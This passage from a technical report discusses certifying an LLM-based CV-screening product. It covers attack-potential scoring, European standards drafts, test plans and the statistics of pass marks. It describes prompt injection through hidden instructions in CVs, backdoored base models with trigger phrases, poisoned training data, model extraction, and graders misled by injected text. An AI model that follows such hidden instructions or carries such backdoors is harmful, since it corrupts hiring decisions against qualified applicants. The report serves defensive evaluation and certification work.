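Laboratories already evaluate products that make mistakes at a known rate. A fingerprint reader, for example, occasionally accepts the wrong finger, and debugging cannot prevent this. These evaluations are a precedent for a requirement that lets some attacks succeed, which a certifier might otherwise hesitate over because most functional requirements, such as demanding a password, are absolute.

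ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard from 2020, adapts the Common Criteria to biometric products by adding extended functional components and extra work for evaluators. One part covers recognition performance and another covers presentation attacks, in which someone presents a fake, such as a silicone finger, to the sensor.

Chance errors and deliberate attacks need separate measurements. Suppose a fingerprint reader wrongly accepts one in 10,000 strangers who use their own fingers. That rate doesn't indicate how often a silicone finger would fool it, which might be one time in five. For the CV-screening product, a chance error is an unaltered weak CV reaching the shortlist, and an attack is the same CV with an instruction inserted. A vendor that quotes only its ranking accuracy has not measured how often such attacks succeed.

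The fingerprint precedent shows that the Common Criteria can accommodate an error rate, but it carries over less well in two respects. First, a ranking of applicants, unlike a fingerprint match, has no agreed right answer, so the sample requirement compares each CV with itself. Second, fake fingers take material and some skill to make, so a tester can work through the known kinds, but a program can write thousands of new texts in an hour, and anyone can copy one that works.

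Even in biometrics, the list of attacks has grown. Working Group 3 (WG 3), the ISO/IEC group that maintains the Common Criteria, reported in its *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025) that a revision of the first part of ISO/IEC 19989 had reached its second working draft. A new project had also begun on detecting injection attacks, in which forged data bypasses the sensor.

### ENISA's two studies

ENISA has twice examined how far existing rules can be applied to AI. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) took the more conservative view in the agency's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. They argued that because AI is essentially software, general-purpose standards either apply to it already or can be applied with guidance. In their example, quality assurance standards already deal with data manipulation but don't use the word "poisoning", so guidance could explain that data poisoning is a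 form of manipulation.

They were mainly considering ISO/IEC 27001 and its quality management counterpart, ISO 9001, and they acknowledged limits. Both standards apply to an organisation, but the right protection depends on the particular system. Some models are opaque, which can hinder ordinary software quality practice. Existing standards did not fully cover the origins of data and AI components. A learned model has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Research on adversarial examples and poisoning was still too active to standardise fully, and its results were often not comparable. They also found no standards for the skills and tools of conformity assessors.

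The argument's strength depends on the attack. It is convincing for weight theft. It is only partly right for data poisoning, because existing controls let through a poisoned application that arrives in the normal way. It is weak for prompt injection, because no guidance can make a language model separate commands from data as ordinary software does.

The agency then studied whether certification itself could cover AI. ETSI's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), a set of slides from a conference of the European telecommunications standards body, describes the method. The team worked through use cases, including one in which a private clinic rents a cloud platform, trains a model on patients' X-rays to detect osteoporosis, and sells the resulting tool to other clinics. For each case, the team considered which laws applied and which certification schemes might fit. It took AI-specific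 threats from draft ISO/IEC guidance and ordinary ones from an existing risk standard, then rated consequences, likelihood and attack potential.

Pascu (2025), an ENISA cybersecurity expert, presented preliminary results in *AI and cybersecurity*, a talk in January 2025. For certification to cover AI systems, she listed these prerequisites:

- extended functional and assurance components, with protection profiles for EUCC and similar "extension profiles" for the planned EU cloud scheme;
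- ways to combine certificates for different parts of a product;
- organisational standards that cover AI-specific threats and controls;
- evaluation standards written for AI and machine learning;
- guidelines for assessing the risks of particular AI systems.

She called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, not a certification scheme. The two studies are compatible, but the second recommends considerably more. The 2023 study emphasized guidance for existing standards, while the 2025 study's list included new requirements and new evaluation methods. The attempt to draft a requirement for the CV-screening product also suggests that both are needed.

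Pascu announced that ENISA would publish the full study and open a consultation on it in the first quarter of 2025. ENISA does not appear to have done so. Its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) lists the year's work on certification, including studies of how EUCC relates to the Cyber Resilience Act and of the uptake of certification, but no study of AI. The report may have left out a published study, or ENISA may have used the work internally. For now, a vendor can cite only the slides, which give the conclusions without the reasoning. The report also records no progress in 2025 on the cloud scheme, one of the two schemes the study proposed to extend.

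ENISA's own advisers have since asked for much the same tools. Their June 2025 opinion, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), recommends that the agency establish evaluation methods, minimum baselines and quantifiable metrics for the security of AI systems. It suggests that a private third party might oversee the baselines, as Euro NCAP does for car safety. The opinion does not bind ENISA, and it presents these ideas as technical guidance on evaluation because the advisers' legal remit excludes certification.

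### Standards in preparation

WG 3 is drafting some of what the feasibility study called for. In April 2024 it began a preliminary project on evaluating AI, number 25240, which it uses as an incubator for standards projects. According to the *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), two standards projects have come out of it, and a separate preliminary study relates to the same problem.

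| Project | Scope | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 26160 | Application notes on AI for existing assurance requirements and work units; possible new functional requirements | First working draft due in June, comments by 31 July |
| ISO/IEC 25959 | An attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition | Updated working draft due in June, comments by 31 July |
| Preliminary study 25543 | Whether the concept of a target of evaluation fits AI, cloud services and processor designs supplied as code | Extended by six months in March |

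ISO/IEC 26160 is the most relevant to the CV vendor. An application note explains how to use an existing requirement in a particular setting, so the standard would give evaluators something like the additional work sketched above. According to ISO/IEC, the document also "considers" AI-specific functional requirements in an extended class. If that class is in the final text, the vendor could choose a requirement from it instead of defending one of its own. A possible overlap with a proposal from ISO/IEC's main AI committee delayed the project until March 2025. WG 3 wants the project to focus on threats and security needs, and regards functional safety and legal compliance as out of scope.

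ISO/IEC 25959 covers uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but ISO/IEC allow its use in other fields "where desired". WG 3 was still asking experts for more attack scenarios in spring 2026, and ISO has since listed a comment round on the project as closed.

The preliminary study is about the more basic question of what can be evaluated. The Common Criteria developed around products that a vendor can hand to a laboratory and a customer can install. The CV-screening product fits this description better than a chatbot on a remote server, but the training that determined its behaviour took place before there was a product, partly at another company. WG 3 is considering a new definition of the target of evaluation, a wider definition of "IT product", or both, which would affect the next revision of the whole standard.

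None of this will help a vendor that wants a certificate soon, because both standards projects are still in the preparatory stage and must pass through committee, enquiry and approval before publication. WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) mentions development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. ISO/IEC 25959 entered the work programme in September 2025, so on those tracks it would appear between March 2027 and September 2028. ISO/IEC 26160 began on 3 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC project data from the German standards body, so it would appear between August 2027 and February 2029. Delays are quite possible, since WG 3 asked at the Nuremberg meeting for nine more months for a different project.

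### Proposals at the 2026 conference

*Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract issued before the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome (28 September to 1 October 2026), describes the work on ISO/IEC 25959. The editors are developing attack scenarios for large language models and AI agents as well as image recognition, so the finished table may be more useful to the CV vendor than its official scope suggests. The abstract mentions a trial of the table on a model target of evaluation only as possible future work. Until someone runs one, nobody will know whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

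ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular protection profile from the testing laboratory CLR Labs, meant for any system based on machine learning. The profile's developers depart from the usual focus on attacks against the model and propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing aimed at AI-specific assets, which they take from the draft European standard prEN 18282.

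Existing laboratories could start this work with the staff they have. It would work well for the CV vendor's model file, training data and document store. It would catch white type in a CV only if the ranking counted as an asset and the testers measured how often attacks succeed, instead of stopping at one success or one failure. A profile that covered the model's files but not its outputs would leave the same gap as the vendor's present certificate.

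National certification bodies are taking an interest too. The ICCC programme included a proposal from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the company Serma Safety & Security for evaluating products that integrate AI. It also included a panel on AI evaluation led by the head of the Italian certification body.

### How evaluators score an attack

An evaluator who gets past a product's defences still has to decide whether the success counts. A weakness that only a large team could exploit should not fail a product that claims to resist amateurs. ISO/IEC 18045 settles this with a table of points for five factors. These are the values in the 2022 edition, which EUCC still uses:

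| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
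| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information that a developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, and "critical" knowledge is information that only a few of the developer's staff have. The window of opportunity reflects how much access the attack needs. It is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and "difficult" if the attacker needs at least a month or at least 100 copies.

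The evaluator adds up the points for finding the weakness and exploiting it. If there are several ways to carry out the attack, the lowest total counts. If the weakness is already public, the evaluator scores the effort of looking it up, not of discovering it. The total falls into one of five bands:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Components the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
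| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

A product passes at a given level if the attack requires more capability than an attacker at that level has. At AVA_VAN.3, for instance, the attack must score at least 14 for the product to pass.

### Two attacks on the CV-screening product

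Suppose the vendor has added the missing claims to its security target and a laboratory finds that two attacks work. In one, an applicant copies a hidden instruction from a web page into a CV. In the other, an outsider fine-tunes a public model so that any CV with a certain phrase gets a top score, uploads the altered copy to a public repository, and waits for the vendor to build on it. An evaluator might score them like this:

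| | Hidden instruction in a CV | Backdoor in a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard, with rented processors: 0 |
| Total | 1 (Basic) | 17 (Moderate) |
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 (EUCC "substantial") | Fail | Pass |
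| AVA_VAN.3 (EUCC "high") | Fail | Pass |
| AVA_VAN.4 and 5 (EUCC "high") | Fail | Fail |

The hidden instruction would stay in the lowest band, with a total of 6, even if the applicant were proficient and spent two weeks practising on the public base model. To pass at AVA_VAN.3, the vendor would need defences that only an expert with a month and restricted knowledge could beat (6 for expertise, 4 for time, 3 for knowledge and 1 for easy access, for a total of 14).

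The backdoor's score is much less certain, because more than half of it comes from the window of opportunity. The standard defines that factor by days of access and copies of the product, which hardly fits an attacker who never touches the product and only hopes for a download. An evaluator who rated the window moderate would score the attack at 11 points, and the product would fail at AVA_VAN.3. An evaluator who thought the attack needed an expert, specialised equipment and restricted knowledge of the vendor's plans would score it at 27, and the product would pass at every level.

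The total also combines planting the backdoor with using it. Planting it takes weeks of work and some luck. Afterwards, any applicant who knows the phrase can type it into a CV, which scores 1. An evaluator could reasonably rate only this second step, on the grounds that vulnerability analysis concerns the product in use and that the life-cycle checks cover the choice of base model. The product would then fail at every level if the laboratory found the backdoor, which is difficult. Smart card evaluators use a version of the table that scores identifying a weakness and exploiting it separately. WG 3 intended ISO/IEC 25959 to be the AI equivalent of that table, so the standard may adopt the same split, which would suit backdoors better.

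*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk in machine learning components, with a case study on autonomous vehicles, also gives a reason to doubt the use of a total. It concludes that no single value can represent an attacker's effort and leaves four values for the user to interpret separately. This does not invalidate the Common Criteria table, which is more a convention for reaching comparable decisions than a measurement. But a convention needs worked cases that evaluators agree on, and laboratories that test language models have very few, whereas smart card laboratories have built up many.

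### When AI tools supply the expertise

Elapsed time and expertise together account for up to 27 of the 57 points an attack can score, and they are the two factors that a capable AI tool reduces most. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in April 2026 by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, warns that AI tools are finding and exploiting software flaws too quickly for the usual patch cycle. It singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a generational jump in autonomous exploit development and adds that open-weight models are catching up. It also cites a Google estimate that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days, so attackers typically start before a patch exists.

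A few years ago, an evaluator might have assumed that an attack through a memory fault in the CV-screening product's open-source file reader would take an expert (6), a month's work (4), easy access (1) and specialised test programs (4). The total of 15 would have let the product pass at AVA_VAN.3. If a proficient person with a widely available AI model can now do the same in a day, the total is 4 and the product, with its code unchanged, fails at every level.

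The table can accommodate this. It scores the expertise the attacker must have, so skill that comes with the tool adds no points, and a tool that anyone can obtain counts as standard equipment. A model that its developer supplies only to vetted users would probably count as specialised, worth 4 points, until an open-weight model could do the same work. But the evaluator's sense of how long a task takes and who can do it goes out of date, which is a serious problem for a certificate that may run for five years.

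There is little evidence for how far to cut the scores. Google's figure measures when exploitation began, not how many hours the attackers worked or how skilled they were, and the average is below zero partly because attackers were already using some flaws in secret. The figure supports lower scores in general but does not show whether a particular attack should lose three points or ten. That July, ENISA (2026) issued what it described as an initial set of recommendations on "machine-speed threats".

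A laboratory can collect better evidence on its own product. It can give the same attack to a proficient tester with current AI tools and to an expert without them, record the hours each one takes, and use the lower total. For the backdoor, an AI tool might shorten the fine-tuning from a month to a week, which would lower the score from 17 to 14, the minimum needed to pass at AVA_VAN.3. The hidden instruction would score 1 with or without AI tools, because it does not require an expert.

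## Planning the extra tests and setting the pass mark

The sample requirement for the CV-screening product leaves blank the percentage of doctored CVs that may reach the shortlist. To fill it in, the vendor needs a test plan and a reason for the number it chooses. The draft European standard prEN 18282 offers a good structure for the plan but probably no numbers. It is still the obvious place to start, because a vendor that follows the final version may gain a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

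### The procedure in prEN 18282

The draft is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which a joint committee of the two European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request. It covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. A product could satisfy every clause and still have an insecure login page, so the draft complements a certificate like the CV vendor's.

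The vendor works through a sequence of steps and documents each one. For the CV-screening product they might go like this:

| Step | What the vendor might record |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Strangers write the input; employers run the server; the vendor sees neither |
| Vulnerabilities | The model reads the vendor's instructions and the CV as one stream of text |
| Threats | An applicant adds a hidden instruction; the base model's publisher plants a backdoor |
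| Risks | How often each is likely to happen, and what it costs the applicants who lose an interview |
| Measures | Extract text only from an image of the page; search past applications for suspicious phrases |
| Verification | Results of tests with doctored CVs and deliberately poisoned training data |

The draft gives the vendor less freedom than the Common Criteria do to choose which threats to list. It has clauses on which AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats to consider, and an annex of AI-specific assets that is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. A vendor could still judge a threat irrelevant, but would have to record both the threat and that judgment.

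The clause on measures covers the five kinds of attack in Article 15 separately and groups the measures for each under prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time. The CV vendor might prevent some planted applications by restricting who can supply past decisions, and detect others by searching for shared phrases. It could respond by withdrawing the affected model and resolve the problem by retraining without the planted files. As a control, recruiters could review a random sample of rejected CVs.

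The definitions also settle some points that the AI Act leaves open. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the draft, defines a "model flaw" as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. Data poisoning includes tampering with retrieved data, so it covers the product's document store. The definition of an adversarial example fits the CV case less well, because it requires a small change to a typical or expected input and an applicant writes the whole CV. "Model evasion" has no such limit and would cover a CV that someone has reworded throughout.

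For verification, the draft lists these kinds of testing:

- poisoning resistance testing;
- adversarial testing, with separate provisions on choosing the attacks, designing the test and deciding how much the attacker knows;
- confidentiality testing;
- testing for exploitable weaknesses in the model or algorithm;
- composite and red-team testing, in which testers can combine attacks as a real opponent would.

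According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. However, it has about twelve pages on measures and fewer than four on verification, and the part on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings. That is too little space to set a pass mark for each attack and type of system, so a vendor will probably have to choose its own figures and defend them.

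### Where the draft stands

The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than originally scheduled. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 6 July as the closing date, while the German body's notice, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), allowed comments until 15 July. The German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), doesn't give the result of the vote and still lists the May draft as the only version. Until CEN and CENELEC announce a result, a vendor should treat the text as a draft that could change.

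The draft may change very little, though. To speed up the AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that a standard can skip the usual formal vote if its enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so even a good objection to the May text might not affect the first edition. During the enquiry, the catalogue entry gave a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. The timing of EN 18286, a quality management standard, suggests that this date is feasible. Its enquiry was due to begin in late 2025, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In July 2026 a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed EN 18286 as published and prEN 18282 as still under development.

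According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only after the Commission has reviewed its content against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the Official Journal. Nobody can claim this presumption for prEN 18282 in December 2026. If the standard is published in January 2027, the Commission will have less than eleven months to review it before Article 15 applies to recruitment systems.

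Outsiders also have a limited view of how the experts reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho addressed this problem in a request to the Commission about the organisations that draft these standards. This matters to an employer because companies that must later pass the tests can help write them.

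### Letting vendors justify an alternative

One of the draft's guiding principles is that AI security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

There is a good technical case for this. Neither the best published backdoor scanner nor the usual mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples suits the CV-screening product, so a standard that required either would make the vendor pay for a tool that does almost nothing. Techniques also change faster than standards, so a fixed list could force vendors to keep a defence that attackers already know how to beat.

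The main objection is that vendors of recruitment software assess themselves, so the same company would declare a technique infeasible, choose the substitute and approve its own justification. The wording also does not distinguish between a technique that nobody knows how to apply and one that the vendor finds expensive. Because the standard permits alternatives, a vendor that used several of them could still claim to follow it and, once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, claim the presumption of conformity.

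The principle is easier to defend for safeguards than for tests. A vendor may be unable to stop a language model from following hidden instructions, but it can nearly always measure how often the model follows them. An employer could reasonably accept any substitute safeguard if the vendor provides results from the same test, run with and without the substitute. If the vendor renders each CV as an image because it cannot train the model to ignore hidden text, it should show how many doctored CVs reached the shortlist before and after the change. A justification without such measurements should carry little weight, and the Commission could press for them when it reviews the standard.

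### Other standards and frameworks

A vendor may offer evidence based on other documents, such as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), a finished European standard also known as EN 304 223. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes it as covering AI systems from design to end of life. The standard requires developers to test a system before release but does not set a maximum success rate for attacks. It excludes systems that academics build only for research.

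ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. The definitions of data poisoning and model theft in prEN 18282 come from a draft of it, so the two documents fit together well. However, ISO/IEC 27090 is only guidance and sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

NIST is preparing two relevant documents. Its control overlays for AI select and adapt security controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use, for particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running an agent. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An organisation can use the profile to set priorities, but a product can't pass or fail it.

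| Document | A measure | A process | A measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Required, or a justified alternative | Required | Tests and acceptance criteria required, probably without fixed figures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Required | Required | Testing required, no figure set |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Suggested | Suggested | None |
| NIST control overlays | Required of organisations that adopt them | Partly, through controls on assessment and monitoring | None |
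| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Left to the organisation | Suggested, as outcomes to work towards | None |
| EN 18286 | Mostly left to other standards | Required | None |

If a vendor says that it follows any of these, an employer still needs to ask what the tests found.

### A test plan for the CV-screening product

The tests from the earlier sections fit into one plan. The second column matters as much as the first because the same attack can look harmless or severe depending on what the tester knows.

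| Attack | Tester's access | Method | Measure | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Training data and software | Plant different numbers of applications in copies of the data and retrain | Change in shortlisting when the trigger is present; share of planted files that staff find | Planted files, training settings, checksum of each model |
| Backdoored base model | Model weights | Scan the product's model among planted and clean copies, without labels | Detection rate for each kind of trigger; false alarms | Scanner versions, key to the unlabelled copies |
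| Doctored CV, ordinary applicant | Public base model; one submission per CV | Copied and home-made texts | Share of weak CVs that reach the shortlist | Every version of each CV, full rankings |
| Doctored CV, informed attacker | Vendor's instructions, filters and exact model file | People and an automated search | Hours and queries before a text works; its success rate on new CVs | All attempts, including failures |
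| Altered selection criteria | Staff account with editing rights | Add a criterion that only one applicant meets | Change in rank; whether the log identifies the editor | Both versions of the criteria, log extracts |
| Model extraction | Recruiter's account | Train copies under several query limits | Agreement with the original, beyond what the base model achieves | Queries, answers, the copies |
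| Leakage of training data | Recruiter's account, then model weights | Guess which CVs were in the data; ask the model to complete them | Accuracy above chance; invented details that the model reveals | Lists of CVs inside and outside the data |
| Weight theft | Recruiter, network intruder, administrator | Try to take every stored copy | Copies obtained with each kind of access | Inventory of copies, steps of each attack |
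| Harmful model output | Control of a stand-in for the model | Return scripts, links and impossible scores | Bad outputs that the rest of the product accepts | Stand-in program, the product's responses |

A laboratory can run the last two rows first, because they need only conventional skills and any fault they reveal is usually quick to fix. Retraining poisoned copies costs the most and can wait. Composite testing can combine several rows. For example, one team could copy the model through a recruiter's account and give the copy to the people who write the doctored CVs.

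The vendor and the laboratory should agree on the measures and the pass marks in writing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise they may be tempted to count only CVs that reached first place, or to leave out a job advertisement on which the product did badly. The records should include the settings that control the model's random choices, because another laboratory would need them to repeat the test.

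The comparison between doctored and unaltered CVs also needs enough cases. Suppose 8 of 200 unaltered CVs (4%) and 12 of 200 others with a hidden instruction (6%) reach the shortlist. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the instruction helps. Using the same CVs with and without the instruction removes much of this noise, as does scoring each version several times.

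### Whether a severity score can serve as the pass mark

Security teams already rate ordinary flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), so a vendor might propose that its product pass if no finding scores 7 or more. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (Bahar and Wazan, 2024) examines whether such scores suit attacks on language models. Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks from research papers, had three language models rate each one with several established systems, including CVSS, and averaged the ratings. They then calculated the scores' coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

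The scores hardly varied from one attack to another, so a vendor cannot use them to decide which attack to address first. Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors in these scoring systems are unsuitable for attacks on language models, especially factors with a fixed set of permitted values, as in CVSS.

The results could have other explanations. Language models may give similar ratings to anything described as an attack, and averaging the ratings of three models smooths out some of the differences. Some of the attacks may also be equally severe. The study would be more convincing if experienced human assessors had rated the same attacks, or if the researchers had compared the scores with measured harm.

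Still, a calculation for the CV-screening product points the same way. In CVSS version 3.1, a hidden instruction is an attack over a network that needs no account and no action by the recruiter. It does not affect confidentiality or availability. That leaves two judgments, each of which changes the score:

| | Low effect on integrity | High effect on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Low attack complexity | 5.3 | 7.5 |
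| High attack complexity | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The same attack can pass or fail a CVSS limit of 7 depending on whether the assessor rates a corrupted ranking as a "high" effect. The formula also has no separate term for the attack's success rate. An assessor could rate an unreliable attack as "high complexity", but an attack that works 2% of the time would then get the same rating as one that works 40% of the time. CVSS is useful for describing a finding to a security team that already works with it, but using it as a pass mark obscures the success rate, which matters most here.

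### Deriving a number from the harm

A better way to set the pass mark is to start from what the employer can tolerate. Suppose 15 applicants for each vacancy send one doctored CV, and the employer wants no more than one vacancy in ten to have any undeserved place on the shortlist as a result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

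1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 15, this stays at or below 10% only if p is at most about 0.7%. An employer that expects 50 such applicants would need p to be at most about 0.2%. The number of cheats is a guess, but an explicit one that the employer can revise.

The laboratory then has to show that the product meets the limit. Even if all n independent trials fail, the true success rate need not be zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a run of n failures would happen only 5% of the time:

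p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

To show a rate of 0.7% or less, the laboratory needs 427 trials without a success. The next table gives the bound for other numbers of trials, and the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once if the true rate equals the bound.

| Trials with no success | Upper bound on success rate | Chance in 10 attempts | Chance in 100 attempts | Chance in 1,000 attempts |
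|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Whenever the attacker has as many attempts as the laboratory had, the last figure is 95%. So if a laboratory tried 100 times and always failed, then at the usual level of confidence it still cannot rule out that someone with 100 attempts would almost certainly beat the product. This is a serious problem when the attacker is a coaching firm with hundreds of clients, though it matters little for an applicant who can apply only once.

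A rule that allows no successes also fails many good products. If the limit is 1%, which takes 299 trials to show, a product with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Allowing one success raises that to about 32%, but the laboratory then needs about 470 trials to support the same claim. A vendor that expects to be close to the limit should pay for a larger test.

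### Trials that are not independent

Both formulas assume independent trials, and tests on language models easily break that assumption. Suppose the testers put each of 10 hidden instructions into 30 CVs and none of the attacks succeeds. Counting these as 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1%. But if an instruction fails on one CV because the model ignores that wording, it will probably fail on the other 29 too. As evidence about whether an eleventh instruction would work, the test is therefore closer to 10 trials than 300, and the upper bound for 10 trials is 26%.

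Repeating one CV is even less informative if the vendor has switched off the model's random choices, because the product then gives the same answer every time. A laboratory should report the number of different texts, CVs and job advertisements it used as well as the total number of runs. With a fixed budget, it usually learns more from new texts than from repeats, though it needs a few repeats to measure the product's random variation.

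### Why the formulas fail against an adaptive attacker

A more basic problem is that, even with thousands of different texts, the upper bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tests. Someone who knows how the product's filter works does not draw from that source. If 1,000 prepared texts all fail, the bound is 0.3% for texts like those, but an informed tester might then write one that works on 80 of 100 CVs.

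The formula for k attempts fails because it treats p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, as fixed. It understates the risk from an attacker who learns from failures, because that attacker's chance of success rises, and a text that works can be reused or sold. The formula can also overstate the risk. If a filter blocks every attack of one type, an attacker gains nothing from another hundred attempts of that type.

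For an informed attacker, the pass mark should therefore include the effort as well as the result. For example, the CV vendor might pass if two skilled testers, with a full description of the filters and 100,000 queries, spend ten working days without finding a text that gets more than 5% of weak CVs onto the shortlist. These figures are illustrative, but another team can try to refute a claim stated this way. Evaluators can also enter the hours and the access in the attack-potential table. The report should also give the best result after each day, since a team that was still improving on the tenth day would probably have done better with more time.

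Testers should choose their best text on one set of CVs and measure its success rate on another, because a text can do well on the first set by luck. Suppose they try 200 texts on 20 CVs each, and every text has a true success rate of 5%. There is a 96% chance that at least one text will work on four or more CVs and appear to have a rate of 20% or higher. Its expected success rate on new CVs would still be 5%.

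The CV vendor would probably fail this part of the test today, judging by how published defences have fared against adaptive attacks. The employer could then refuse the product or set a limit on the share of doctored CVs that get past both the product and the recruiter. If half of all doctored CVs reach the shortlist and recruiters who read them reject 90%, 5% get through. The laboratory would have to measure that rejection rate with recruiters who don't know they are being tested. Even a good result would not account for qualified applicants who lose their places on the shortlist to doctored CVs, because the recruiter never reads those applicants' CVs.

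### Agreement between laboratories

A pass mark has limited use if the result depends on which laboratory the vendor hires. Two laboratories following the same plan can differ in the CVs they write, their testers' skill and how they decide whether an attack has worked.

Simple agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. Suppose two laboratories each judge the same 100 attacks and each reports five successes. They agree on 92 of the 100 verdicts, which sounds good. But they agree on only one of the successes, and the other 91 are attacks that both considered failures. Two laboratories that picked five successes at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

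κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

That comparison covers only the verdicts. To compare the laboratories' ability to find attacks, an organiser has to give each of them the same product to test separately. Some copies should contain planted weaknesses, so that at least part of the test has a known answer. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, already calls for them to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist. Until there is one for language models, an employer with a lot at stake could commission a second laboratory for just the informed-attacker test, where skill matters most.

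### Errors by automated graders

Tests with thousands of attempts usually need an automated grader, often another language model, to decide which attempts succeeded. The main test of the CV-screening product needs only a simple program that checks whether a CV is on the shortlist. The laboratory would still need a more capable grader to judge whether a summary misrepresents a CV, or whether the model has revealed part of a past applicant's file.

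A grader's false alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader flags 90% of the successful attacks and 2% of the failed ones. In 10,000 attempts, it flags 90 correctly and 198 wrongly. The apparent success rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, so a product that meets a limit of 2% would seem to fail. People can correct this by checking all 288 flagged cases.

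Missed successes are harder to find, because nobody normally looks at the unflagged cases. If a grader recognises only 80% of successes and flags nothing in 300 trials, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. To estimate how many successes the grader misses, people have to read a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Even if a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, by the same formula up to 1% of the unflagged cases could still be successes, or about 100 in 10,000.

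A grader that is itself a language model reads text written by an attacker, so an instruction that misleads the product may also mislead the grader. The laboratory should use a different model for grading from the one in the product, give it only the output it needs to judge, and include some attacks known to have succeeded to check that the grader still recognises them.

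## Keeping the result valid when the model changes

A test result applies only to the model the laboratory tested. The CV vendor will probably want to fine-tune its model again once it has another year of recruiters' decisions, and it may switch to a newer base model. After each change, the vendor has to work out which results still hold. EUCC has procedures for changed products, but they are based on experience with code and chips.

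### How EUCC handles a changed product

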